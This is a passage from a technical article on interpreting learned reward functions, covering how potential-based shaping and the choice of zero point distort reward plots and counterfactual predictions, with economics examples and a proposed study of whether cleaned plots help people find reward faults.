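In a task that can end early, the same per-step penalty can change the best policy. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.2. The agent can end the episode by reaching a goal in three steps, earning 1 on the last, or by taking an exit in one step, earning 0.5. Without the penalty, the goal returns 0.81 and the exit returns 0.5, so the agent should go to the goal. With the penalty, the goal returns 0.81 − 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.27 and the exit returns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30, so the agent should take the exit.

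A formula that removes shaping as if the task never ended also removes a constant reward for keeping an episode going. For a reward of c at every step, EPIC gives c + γc − c − γc = 0. The pendulum task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has a reference reward of 1 for every step in which the pole stays up. Because the episode ends when the pole falls, this constant is the agent's only incentive to keep it up, but a plot of the reward after EPIC would be blank. The study left this task out of its distance calculations but included a hopping robot that earns a constant bonus for not falling. EPIC ignores that bonus too, although it affects how much the agent gains by staying upright.

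Requiring a potential of zero wherever an episode ends fixes this. In the example with the exit, shaping with a potential of −2 in every other state then cancels the step cost. Ordinary steps get −0.2 − 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 0, and the last step gets −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. The plot then shows a bonus of 1.8 for ending the episode, which makes it clear that a step cost encourages ending the episode sooner.

### Rewards that depend on the past

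Potential shaping assumes that the reward depends only on the current transition. Suppose the agent should pick up a key in B before entering G, which ends the task. The true reward for entering G is 1 with the key and 0 without it. A network whose only input is the agent's position must give the same output in both cases. If the agent had the key in 60% of arrivals in the training data, a network that predicts the average will output 0.6 for entering G. The plot will look clean and show no trace of the key, but an agent trained on this reward will go straight to G and get a true reward of 0.

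Adding the key to the state solves this, because "in A with the key" and "in A without the key" become different states. The potential must also be able to differ between them. Suppose γ is 0.9 and people gave credit for picking up the key, so that the potential in A is 4 with the key and 0 without it. Waiting in A then scores −0.4 with the key and 0 without it. A cleaning program that gives A a single potential changes both values by the same amount, so the gap of 0.4 stays on the plot, where a reader might take it for a penalty for holding the key. The potential network should therefore receive everything the reward network receives, such as the last four frames in an Atari game.

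### Conclusions that depend on the zero point

Even when shaping has been removed perfectly, a plot of the reward has a zero point that somebody chose. Economists have studied the consequences of such choices in dynamic discrete choice models, and their results also apply to rewards learned from demonstrations, by an equivalence that Kang proves.

The economist Gao (2026) gives a general test in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*. A conclusion is independent of the chosen representative only if it is the same for every member of the equivalence class. Percentages often fail this test. A temperature rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

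*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows how this can affect a prediction. In its example, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while it operates, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. An economist who sees only the firm's choices must assume a value for one of these amounts, usually zero, to estimate the others. The table compares the true model with two such estimates.

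| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff in the period of entry | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Payoff from staying in a strong market | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of entering a weak market | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same, with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

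The estimates are the true payoffs plus potential shaping, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a potential of 0 for a firm outside the market. A potential of 10 for a firm inside the market produces the column with no scrap value, and a potential of −110 produces the column with no fixed cost. All three models therefore predict the same behavior, with or without a subsidy of a fixed amount.

Their predictions about the percentage subsidy differ because each takes 10% of a different entry cost. The subsidy's true value is 0.9. If the fixed cost is set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35, and the model predicts that almost every firm will enter. If the scrap value is set to zero, entry earns 0.5 rather than costing anything, so the "subsidy" becomes a small tax and the model predicts a change in the wrong direction.

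An engineer can make the same mistake when editing a learned reward. Suppose the engineer halves the reward for moving from A to G in the three-state example. In the original version, that reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and going straight to G still returns more than going through B (9.5 against 9). In the shaped version, it falls from 10 to 5, and going straight to G returns only 5, so the agent goes through B for a return of 9. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for moving from A to G would have had the same effect in both versions.

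*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, differences in return between two policies that start from the same state pass Gao's test. Statements such as "three times as bad" fail the test.

The choice of zero can also affect behavior if the dynamics or the discount factor change. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes work by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, who found that this choice introduced important biases into predictions about such changes.

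Outside data can help determine the potential. In a study of US farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues treated resale prices as a measure of the land's value function. They used the prices to test an earlier model that had set some of the costs of changing land use to zero, and rejected it. The old and new models predicted the same long-run response to crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting crops, such as a fertilizer tax might cause. Expert ratings of how promising each state is could provide similar information about a learned reward.

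### Do people judge cleaned plots more accurately?

No published study appears to have tested whether people find more errors, or predict behavior better, with cleaned plots than with raw ones. The closest evidence comes from studies of other ways to explain a reward or an agent.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested a score that helped practitioners choose between rewards. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. In endless tasks, shaping doesn't change the reward's ranking as long as the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, so the score doesn't require choosing a zero point. But the study had only 11 participants, and it tested a number rather than a plot.

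*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) found that explanations based on features of the task led people to give demonstrations that better corrected a robot's misaligned reward. One participant said that seeing the path the robot rated best made its flaws easier to identify. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested how well people understand an agent's preferences when shown the outcomes of actions it did not take, or a breakdown of its expected reward. Neither study compared raw and cleaned rewards.

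Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four ways to measure how well a person understands a reward. Participants describe in their own words what the robot cares about, pick the relevant features from a list, choose the best of several trajectories, and demonstrate the behavior they think is best. Sanneman and Shah warn that someone who understands every part of a reward may still be unable to work out the best plan from it. An experiment on reward plots with the shaping removed should therefore test whether participants can identify the best behavior, as well as whether they understand the plot.

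Their score for demonstrations needs a small change first, because it divides the return of the person's demonstration by the best possible return, and this ratio depends on the potential. In the three-state example, a person who starts in B and waits one step before going to G scores 0.9 under the original reward (9 out of 10) but 0.8 under the shaped reward (4 out of 5). Measuring returns on a scale from a random policy to the best one, as *MAVRL* does, removes this dependence.

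The experiment could use rewards with known faults and matching rewards without them. The researchers would add different potentials to all of them and randomly assign each participant to see raw plots, cleaned plots, or cleaned plots with the removed potential alongside. Participants would say whether the reward has a fault, where it is, and which of two routes an agent would take. Some pairs of plots should show equivalent rewards, so that "no difference" is sometimes the right answer. Some faults should lie on transitions outside the plot, to test whether a cleaned plot makes people overconfident. Using more than one cleaning formula would show how much the zero point affects participants' answers.

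Such a study would have to be fairly large. If people are right 65% of the time with raw plots, reliably detecting an improvement to 80% takes roughly 140 independent judgments per group. Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so the study would need more. Some of the rewards should come from networks trained on real human feedback, because the noise that remains after cleaning could make their plots much harder to read than those of hand-made examples.
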